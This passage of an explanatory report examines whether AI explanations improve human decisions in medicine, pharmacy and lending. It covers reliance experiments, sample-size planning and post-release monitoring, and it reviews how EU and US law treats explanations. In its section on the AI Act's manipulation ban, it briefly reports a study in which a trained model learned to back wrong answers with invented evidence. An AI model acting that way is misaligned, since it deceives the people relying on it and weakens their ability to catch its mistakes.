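| Answer and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

News reports such as DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) give the changes as 13.4% and 21.1%, but these are percentage points, not relative changes. Xu and colleagues describe the average rise across all groups, from 69.7% to 75.8%, as 6.1%, whereas the relative increase would be 8.8%. The figures for written explanations are also consistent with percentage points, since (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 is about 7.7.

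Most of the 13.4 and 21.1 points came from the AI's answer itself. Compared with the answer alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. At this AI's accuracy, the explanation does more harm than good if turning a right decision wrong does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as turning a wrong one right does good. The threshold for Khanna's medical students was similar, at 3.5.

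Accuracy also gives equal weight to both possible mistakes, though missing a melanoma is far more serious than mistaking a harmless mole for one. Most of the improvement came from people correctly recognising harmless moles, which spares them worry and perhaps a trip to the doctor. A company testing an app like this should count missed melanomas separately.

In the second part of the study, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photo. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. Their accuracy rose by about 25.8 percentage points with the AI's answer alone and 17.7 with a written explanation. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with only the AI's prediction, but the 8-point difference could easily be due to chance.

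Written explanations seemed to give the physicians a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with explanations and 0.08 without AI.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resist the AI's mistakes, because wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. They suggest that physicians check an explanation against what they already know, while lay people use it to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the physicians' accuracy was already low, and a physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis is no less accurate than before. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a better test.

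The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was. This measure has a similar problem, because a student who rejected the AI's wrong answers but couldn't name the right disease would still count as deferential.

Having people answer before they see the AI's advice may make them less deferential, but the evidence is mixed, as it was in Spillner's study. Among physicians who got written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first. But the order did not significantly affect final accuracy in either part of the study.

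Explanations can affect even people in the same profession differently. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues found that explanations made some of the ten sonographers better at estimating the age of a foetus and others worse. The pharmacy should therefore recruit enough new and experienced staff to report results for each group separately.

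### Marks on brain scans

Visual annotations worked better in an experiment on reading head scans. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees looked for bleeding inside the skull in 50 scans. Each person reviewed every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's answer, and with the answer plus annotations on the scan.

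Rejecting right advice harmed people's diagnoses more than following wrong advice did. The annotations reduced this underreliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. One likely reason is that an annotation shows the doctor where to look, so the doctor can check for blood there. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check.

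*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that correct AI advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. For a doctor who diagnoses 80% of scans correctly alone, that would mean an increase to about 88%. The comparison is with doctors working without AI, so the figure includes the benefit of the AI's answer. It also excludes the 20% of cases in which the AI was wrong. The finding that annotations reduced underreliance is better evidence that the annotations themselves helped.

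Other kinds of visual explanation have done less well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with a heatmap as well, but the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. A heatmap shows the areas that influenced the model, which may not be where a doctor would look to check the diagnosis.

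Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports that physicians trusted the AI more quickly when it highlighted part of the image, whether or not its advice was right. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6%.

Professionals may still be more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers over 300 medical professionals and six kinds of diagnosis, also found that rejecting good advice was the more common and more harmful error. For a tool that doctors tend to ignore, the main measure should probably be how often they accept its right answers. For a public app like the one in Xu's experiment, it should be how often people reject the wrong ones.

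### How many people to test

Suppose pharmacists reject 30% of the AI's wrong recommendations when they see only its answer, and the company wants to know whether a rationale raises this to 40%. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The number of judgements about wrong answers in each group is then

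n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.3 and p₂ is 0.4. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. This gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 353.

Judgements by the same person tend to be similar, because a careful pharmacist is careful throughout, so another judgement from that person adds less information than one from someone new. If each person judges m wrong answers and the correlation between one person's judgements is ρ, the company has to multiply the number of judgements it would need if they were independent by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four wrong answers each and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.3, and the company needs about 459 judgements, or 115 people, per group.

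| Wrong answers per person | Multiply the total by | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 353 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 194 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 115 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 75 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 55 |

Each wrong answer added to the test reduces the number of people needed by less than the one before. However many wrong answers each person judges, the company would need at least 35 people per group. That minimum depends on the correlation, which is a guess until a pilot study measures it. If the correlation were 0.3 and each person judged four wrong answers, the company would need about 168 people per group.

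The number of people needed depends even more on the size of the effect. If each person sees four wrong answers, detecting a rise from 30% to 50% takes about 29 people per group, but detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 446.

The formula doesn't account for differences between the wrong answers. If everyone sees the same four wrong answers, one unusually convincing rationale could decide the result. Drawing each person's cases from a larger pool is safer. Xu and colleagues did this by picking each lay person's 12 photos from 82.

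The next table applies the same assumptions to published experiments, to show the smallest rise from 30% that each could reliably detect.

| Experiment | Judgements of wrong answers per condition | Smallest detectable rise |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles or logic questions | 80 | 24 points |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | about 96 | 21 points |
| Palod and colleagues, exam problems | 100 | 22 points |
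| Xu and colleagues, lay people | about 312 | 11 points |
| Gaube and colleagues, brain scans | about 1,250 | 7 points or less |

Most of these experiments could easily miss a ten-point improvement. The brain-scan study was much less likely to miss one, even with only 125 people, because everyone judged about ten wrong answers in every condition, and comparing each person's results across conditions removes much of the variation between people. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) also collected many judgments per person, with 85 doctors and medical students judging 80 X-rays each, and found that written explanations led to overreliance.

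A study's size doesn't make up for a poor design, though. The review of medical imaging rated only 8 of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. One of those eight tested three kinds of explanation on 118 non-experts, so its results may not apply to doctors.

### What laboratory studies miss

Laboratory studies usually include far more mistakes than a good product makes. If the pharmacy's AI gets 2% of prescriptions wrong, a pharmacist would have to review 200 to see four mistakes, which might take a whole working day. A test in which 20% of the answers are wrong needs only 20 prescriptions. But pharmacists who see a mistake every few minutes will probably be more alert than those who see a few a day. The company could give some pharmacists the full 200 to see how much this matters.

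The condition the AI detects may also be rarer in practice than in the test. Suppose an AI detects 90% of brain bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans. If half of the test scans show a bleed, one flag in ten is false. If only 5% of a hospital's scans show one, about two flags in three are false, and doctors may start to ignore the flags. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* stresses that disruptive false alarms and local conditions affect how useful such tools are.

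A tool that helps in a controlled test may make little difference in routine hospital work. EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* describes a study of 9,954 head scans at one medical centre, where AI assistance did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy or reporting time. This doesn't contradict Gaube's result, because the study tested a different system and did not test explanations.

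Time pressure is easier to reproduce. In the brain-scan trial, annotations did not significantly shorten reading time compared with working alone, which suggests that people still needed time to check them. A doctor with a queue of patients may skip the check but still feel more confident. A company can test people under their usual workload and interruptions.

Accountability is harder to simulate, because volunteers in an experiment don't have to worry about being sued. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who reject an AI's advice may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this might go along with the AI despite doubts. Legal risk could also encourage doctors to check their work. *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026) describes a study in which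 mock jurors' views of a radiologist's liability depended on how many times the radiologist had reviewed the scan.

Finally, as people use a system over several months, they may learn which of the AI's answers to doubt, or they may stop reading its explanations. The pharmacy could find out which happens by introducing the rationale at randomly chosen branches and comparing them with the others for six months.

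### After release

In Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that people who are used to an AI performing well may not notice when an update makes it worse, and advises each hospital to test its system regularly on cases representative of its own patients. An update could also make the AI slightly more accurate but its remaining mistakes much more convincing, so these cases should include known mistakes, to check whether the new model's explanations still help readers catch them.

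Usage data show which recommendations people accepted, but seldom whether those recommendations were right. The pharmacy therefore needs an experienced pharmacist to recheck a random sample of accepted and rejected recommendations without seeing the AI's answers. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a sample of 2,500 will contain about 50 mistakes. If pharmacists accepted 60% of those mistakes, the margin of error for that rate would be about 14 percentage points, so it may take months to detect a small change in it.

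Several signs can give an earlier warning that an explanation is failing:

- People accept answers faster than they could read the explanation. A 100-word rationale takes about 24 seconds at 250 words a minute, so a typical time of five seconds means that few people are reading it.
- They accept low-confidence answers as often as high-confidence ones.
- They open fewer sources but accept just as many answers.
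- Their acceptance rate stays the same after an update makes the AI less accurate.
- Colleagues or customers find more mistakes in answers that people had accepted.
- People reject more answers that later prove right, or turn the AI off.
- New staff accept many more of the wrong answers found in the recheck than experienced staff do.

Some of these signs can have harmless causes. An expert who has already reached the same answer doesn't need to read the rationale, and people may open fewer sources because they have learned which ones are reliable. If several signs appear together, the company can hide the rationale from a random half of its pharmacists and compare how many wrong recommendations each half accepts.

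## What current law requires of AI explanations

The pharmacy chain in these examples chooses to test whether pharmacists decide better with its rationale. The law seldom requires such a test. Lawmakers can require an explanation, specify what it must contain, or set a standard for its effect on the reader. Existing rules mostly require an explanation or specify its contents.

When a bank's AI recommends refusing a loan, the loan officer must decide whether to follow the recommendation, and the applicant whether to challenge a refusal. Most experiments on AI explanations put people in the officer's position, but the legal right to an explanation usually belongs to the applicant.

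### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, separates providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. If a bank buys its loan model from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

The most detailed duties on explanations apply only to high-risk systems. Some are stand-alone systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Others are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A general chatbot answering a question about Brazil's population is in neither group, so these duties don't protect its users.

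The European Commission's web pages *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 86* give the wording as amended in July 2026. Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, anything likely to affect that accuracy and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

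Article 13 covers what information providers must give deployers. It probably doesn't require an explanation of every answer, because providers have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Performance figures for particular groups may be more useful than such explanations. In Gurney and colleagues' experiment, people made better decisions when they knew how the AI had performed on similar cases. But the provider gives these figures to the bank, and they will help a loan officer only if the bank puts them on the officer's screen.

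Article 14 also binds providers, who can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The article comes closest to setting a standard for the effect on users. The provider must enable the people overseeing a system to interpret its output correctly, to override it, and to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it. The Act calls this tendency automation bias, as psychologists do. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

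Knowing about automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. Skitka's students knew that their monitoring aid could be wrong, yet they followed most of its wrong recommendations. A provider might argue that a warning and an hour of training satisfy the wording on automation bias, even if users go on accepting wrong answers. But Article 14 begins by requiring a design that people can oversee "effectively", which gives a regulator some grounds for asking whether the warning works.

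For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. This requirement resembles cognitive forcing. Police and border authorities can be exempt where the step is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them. Article 26 doesn't specify what overseers should see on their screens, but a bank that gave its loan officers no time to check recommendations would have trouble showing that it supported them.

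Article 4's staff training duty applies to providers and deployers of any AI system, including ordinary chatbots. Until July 2026, they had to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. The amending regulation, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), weakened this to a duty to support staff in developing that knowledge. It explicitly doesn't require companies to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

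Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes certain decisions about them based on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right doesn't extend to AI that manages critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

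A bank could therefore owe the applicant an account of what the AI recommended, what the loan officer did with it, and which facts mattered. If the officer accepts nearly every recommendation within five seconds, the bank would have to disclose that to describe the AI's role honestly. Few banks will want to tell applicants this, so Article 86 may give them an indirect reason to care about overreliance.

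### Dates, guidelines and standards

The 2026 amendments delayed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13, 14 and 26. These requirements now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in already regulated products from 2 August 2028 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

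It isn't clear whether an applicant can rely on Article 86 yet. The article belongs to a chapter that the amendments did not postpone, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* also notes that obligations outside the targeted amendments keep their dates. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to Annex III until December 2027. If an applicant claimed the right today, the bank could reply that its loan model isn't legally high-risk yet.

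The requirements for medical devices may become lighter. Under the amendments, the Commission can limit requirements such as Articles 13 and 14 where existing product law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements are affected.

Companies also have little detailed official guidance. The Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk in May 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports that the final version is due by the start of August 2027. The Commission also has deadlines for guidance on risk management, quality management and monitoring after sale, but the Forum lists none specifically for guidance on Articles 13, 14 or 86. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asks for guidelines on Article 86.

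If a provider follows an official European standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Delays to these standards were one reason for postponing the rules. The most relevant one, provisionally named prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and was unfinished as of December 2025. A standard could eventually specify how to test whether oversight is effective. Until one does, providers have to decide for themselves what evidence to collect.

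### Spain's deliberate mistakes

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published a practical guide to Article 14. It isn't binding, and it refers to the Act before the amendments, but it is much more concrete than the law. To help users interpret an AI's output, AESIA recommends moving from general information to details, adapting the language to each reader, and using counterfactuals. In its example of a system for awarding financial aid, a family whose application fails would learn why, and what would have to be different for it to succeed.

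To check for automation bias, AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately gives some wrong answers so that the deployer can see whether users notice. Its main example is an insulin pump that proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood readings. In this test of error recovery, the doctor has to spot the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one.

AESIA recommends that providers build this mode and that deployers use it before release and in training. It advises against using the mode in live systems, where users could act on a deliberate mistake. That is sensible for insulin, although users may then know they are being tested and be more careful than usual.

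The guide treats the exercise as a test of people, but with a small change it would also test explanations. The deployer could mix in some correct doses, show the rationale to only a random half of the doctors, and compare the two halves.

AESIA also recommends recording what the system proposed and what the person finally decided. If a hospital later learns which proposals were right, it can use these records to calculate how often people accepted right and wrong proposals, without a special study.

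### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, whether or not a system is high-risk, and binds both providers and deployers. One prohibition covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only when the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

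The rule applies to an explanation's effect on the user, even if the provider didn't intend that effect. But few bad explanations would meet all the conditions. The Brazil paragraph misled people without doing them significant harm. A convincing rationale for the wrong drug could do serious harm, but it is hard to call the rationale a manipulative or deceptive technique if the model just made a mistake. Wen and colleagues trained a model that learned to support wrong answers with invented evidence, although nobody wanted it to. It is uncertain whether a court would call such behavior a deceptive technique.

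The ban on manipulation would apply much more clearly to a company that knowingly designed explanations to push customers into ruinous loans. It has been in force since February 2025. The 2026 amendments did not change its wording, but they added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

### Automated decisions and data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018, whether or not a system is high-risk. It binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. Under Article 15, a person subject to certain automated decisions can ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

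Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union read this broadly, ruling that an automated credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender or another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. So an agency can't always escape the rule by pointing out that somebody else made the final decision.

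In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what "meaningful information" requires. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit standing too low (the Court's *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision.

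According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the controller has to describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their personal data it used. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which would be a counterfactual explanation.

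If the controller thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must ask an authority or court to weigh the competing interests rather than decide for itself.

The ruling covers whether an explanation must be given and what it must contain, and it comes close to requiring a faithful one. BEUC quotes a passage in which the Court refers to how the controller obtained the result of the "actual" profiling. A language model could easily write a clear letter attributing a refusal to an applicant's debts when the real reason was her postcode, but that letter wouldn't describe the actual profiling. The judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) also deals with verifying the accuracy of the information controllers provide.

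An explanation can help an applicant catch mistakes that a loan officer would miss. For example, the officer may have no reason to doubt a mistyped debt, but the applicant will recognise the mistake when she sees the figure. She can't spot it if the letter says only "your debts are high for your income", so a useful explanation should include the figures.

Article 86 of the AI Act should help when a loan officer genuinely considers an AI's recommendation and then makes the decision. That decision may not be automated enough for the GDPR, even after the SCHUFA ruling, but Article 86 requires only that the deployer acted on the basis of the AI's output. AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. This argument has some merit, since Article 86 gives way where another EU right applies.

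### Medical software in the United States

In the United States, an explanation can help exempt medical software from regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many kinds of software, but in 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the resulting division between "device" software, which the FDA regulates, and "non-device" software, which is exempt.

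The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from 29 January that replaced a version issued three weeks earlier, sets out four criteria. To be exempt, software must meet all of them:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
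3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives them recommendations.
4. The developer intends it to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, and not to rely primarily on the recommendation.

Pharmacists count as health professionals here, so an American pharmacy chain's prescription checker might qualify if it worked from patients' records. An AI that marks bleeding on brain scans can't qualify, however good its explanations are, because it analyses images. The melanoma app in Xu's experiment wouldn't qualify either, because it analyses images and because its users were members of the public. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the January revision still covers only software for professionals.

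The fourth criterion covers whether the software gives an explanation and what that explanation contains, and it applies to developers who want the exemption. Frier Levitt reports that the FDA recommends identifying the software's purpose, intended patients and required inputs, and describing in plain language how the algorithm was built and validated. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* also lists data quality, the software's limitations and patient-specific information. The patient-specific information probably helps most with a single decision, since a pharmacist can check a recommended dose against the patient's weight but has little use for a paragraph about training data.

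The criterion depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible. Its wording doesn't require usability testing, in which a developer watches people use a product to see whether they can use it as intended. The FDA's guidance isn't binding, so any advice it gives on such testing is optional. Testing would still be wise, because the developer's claim that pharmacists can independently review the basis for a recommendation is weak if they can't find that basis or never look at it.

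Even a usability test might miss overreliance. In the study of 46 physicians, participants accepted more wrong answers when they had citations. A pharmacist might be able to open a citation and still find a wrong recommendation more convincing because of it. The developer could then meet the fourth criterion with a feature that made decisions worse. Because exempt software isn't a device, the FDA wouldn't assess its safety and effectiveness before sale.

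A pharmacist also needs time to review an explanation. Covington notes that the FDA moved its concern about time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that software for such decisions may not allow independent review. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is.

The FDA has not defined "time-critical", but one of its examples suggests what the term means. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the January text, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from facts such as smoking and blood pressure. If the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the rules apply. It is unclear whether they apply to software that warns of a problem next week.

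### American lending notices

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give applicants specific reasons for refusing them credit, or to tell them that they can ask for those reasons. The duty is in the statute, so it doesn't depend on regulators' current guidance about AI. It applies whether a person, a simple scorecard or a neural network made the decision, and a lender can't avoid it by choosing a model too complex to explain.

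Under the official commentary on the rules, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. This requirement, like the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, favours faithful explanations over plausible ones. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The regulators' sample form includes the reason "excessive obligations in relation to income", which could be accurate and still leave the applicant unaware that someone had mistyped her debts.

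### Deceptive explanations

Consumer-protection law doesn't usually require an AI company to explain an answer, but it can penalize the company for a misleading explanation. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

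The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading practices, and BEUC suggests that it could apply to some AI-driven decisions. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows that the AI Act leaves consumer-protection law in place.

These laws apply most clearly to false statements about the product itself. One clear example is a company that displays "97% confident" when it knows that such answers are right only 80% of the time. Another is a company that shows a "thinking" message while the system does no extra reasoning. The case against a company is weaker when an AI's explanation contains an unintentional error, particularly if the company has told users that the AI makes mistakes.

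Regulators can't rely on users to report a miscalibrated AI, since most people who used one in Li's experiment didn't notice the miscalibration. Regulators would do better to ask the company for its calibration data.

American companies must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they advertise it. A company that advertises that its explanations help doctors catch mistakes therefore needs evidence that they do. This rule doesn't require evidence if the company provides the same explanations without advertising that benefit.

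### What the rules don't ask companies to prove

The last column of the table shows whether each rule expressly requires evidence that an explanation improves users' decisions.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it governs | Status | Evidence of better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers | Staff training | In force, weakened in July 2026 | No |
| AI Act, Article 5 (manipulation) | Providers and deployers | Harmful effects on behaviour | Since February 2025 | No |
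| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Existence and content of information for deployers | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Effect on overseers, in general terms | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Not expressly |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Who oversees the system, and notice to people affected | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
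| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of most Annex III systems | Existence and content | Formally since August 2026 | No |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Controllers | Existence and content | Since 2018 | No |
| FDA's fourth criterion | Developers who want the exemption | Existence and content | Law since 2016, current guidance since January 2026 | No |
| US lending notices | Lenders | Existence and content | In force | No |
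| Deception law | Businesses | Content likely to mislead | In force | Only to support advertised claims |

Suppose a European bank finds that showing its loan officers a new rationale has raised the share of wrong recommendations they accept from 60% to 75%. The bank could still give applicants accurate reasons, train its officers and warn them about automation bias. Article 14 offers the best argument against the software company that supplied the rationale, because oversight that misses three quarters of the mistakes is hard to call effective, and the company must show in its technical documentation that its system complies. But Article 14 sets no maximum acceptance rate and doesn't require a comparison with officers who see no rationale. Without that comparison, nobody would know that the rationale had led officers to accept more wrong recommendations.

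## Whether the form of explanations should be regulated

The bank in the last example has no clear duty to find out that its rationale is doing harm. Lawmakers could create that duty by requiring companies to test explanations before using AI for important decisions. They could also prescribe the form of explanations, rely on lawsuits, leave the choice to designers and standards bodies, or restrict the AI itself. The EU's AI Act is a useful place to start because Article 14 already mentions automation bias.

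### Who answers for automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the Act's requirement that providers enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. As far as they know, no earlier EU law had named a cognitive bias, and they find no explanation for why the Act names only this one.

The Act places this duty on the provider, but automation bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. A company that sells loan software controls the screen and the instructions, while the bank that uses it controls the loan officers' workload, training and accountability. All of these can affect automation bias, so a well-designed rationale may fail if officers have 30 seconds per application. Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 14 together with the deployer's duties in Article 26 and conclude that deployers must also address the causes they control. They call this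 reading plausible, but the Act doesn't state it.

They also reject the idea that a provider can issue a warning without checking whether it works, because Article 14 requires effective oversight.

Enforcing the duty is difficult because awareness is a state of mind. Accepting a single mistake from the AI doesn't prove automation bias, since a careful officer might have made the same mistake. Proof usually requires evidence from many decisions, preferably in an experiment, and re-enacting a bank's lending process for a court would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers were told and how long they spent on each decision.

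Sometimes people disagree about which decisions were wrong. Suppose a provider of hiring software treats a shortlist as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. The AI picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer who approves the list may be deferring to the AI, or may reasonably think a difference of one person isn't unfair. EU discrimination law doesn't bind the overseer to the provider's threshold.

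A strict duty could also make people too sceptical. To avoid fines, a provider might express doubt about every answer, which would lead overseers to reject more of them. This would harm the deployer and the applicants whom the AI had assessed correctly. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk in order to protect human autonomy. The risk is serious in medicine, where Gaube and colleagues found that underreliance did more harm than overreliance.

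The Act also has a gap, because providers can decide for themselves that some Annex III systems aren't high-risk, for example because a system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Article 14 won't apply to such a system, even though people may still defer to it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest making providers consider automation bias before they claim this exception.

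Laux and Ruschemeier mainly propose that the official European standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. The reference would cover other biases too, such as the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Ideally it would apply to both providers and deployers. Companies would have to keep up with the research, so lawmakers wouldn't need to rewrite the rules after each new finding. Laux and Ruschemeier say the best evidence might come from testing every oversight arrangement, but they doubt lawmakers would impose the cost. A checklist that psychologists have verified would be cheaper.

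They chose standards partly because they thought an amendment to the Act was unlikely. The EU did amend it in July 2026, but Article 14 still requires only awareness of automation bias.

The proposal would work better for test methods than for particular designs. Researchers broadly agree on how to find out whether an explanation helps, but their results differ so much between tasks that a company could find a study to support almost any design.

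### Requiring evidence before deployment

Walter (2023), in *Human oversight done right*, proposes testing, for every high-risk use of AI, whether human oversight works. He also wants decision-makers to receive feedback on their past decisions so they can learn from them. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article published while the Act was still a proposal, calls for randomised trials as part of the assessment a system must pass before sale. The article argues that nobody should deploy a system in its current form if oversight can't prevent its biases.

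The best argument for mandatory trials is that other evidence can miss the problem. The bank's officers could understand the rationale, like it and complete their training, yet accept more mistakes than before. Experience may not correct this. The opinion article reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

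*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares trials with checklists. A checklist might include whether overseers know that they tend to trust AI too much, and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap, but a company could tick every box while its staff accepted most of the AI's mistakes. Trials measure whether staff catch the mistakes, but they require expertise that many companies lack, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the trials.

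Langer and colleagues suggest running a trial when a checklist gives an unclear result. It would be safer to decide based on the stakes whether to run one, because the bank's checklist could give a clear result and still be wrong.

Testing an explanation can be expensive. Suppose doctors accept 60% of an AI's wrong answers without a rationale, and a regulator wants evidence that a rationale doesn't raise this by five percentage points or more. Under the assumptions of the pharmacy's test, with four wrong answers per person, the company would need about 490 doctors in each group. Ruling out only a rise of ten points or more would take about 123 per group. A small company would struggle to afford either trial, so a regulator might limit the requirement to the most dangerous uses or let several companies share a trial.

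Another objection is that laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary work, where people are probably less alert. Busy staff may miss mistakes that trial participants catch, but they will probably accept many mistakes if the participants did. A trial is therefore better evidence for rejecting an explanation than for approving one, and companies would still need to monitor the explanations they keep.

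### Prescribing or forbidding particular forms

A rule about form is much easier to follow and enforce. If the law required a confidence display, an inspector could see in minutes whether a product had one. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, small businesses won't know whether they comply, and almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. A prescribed form would also limit how far companies can compete to write the most convincing rationale.

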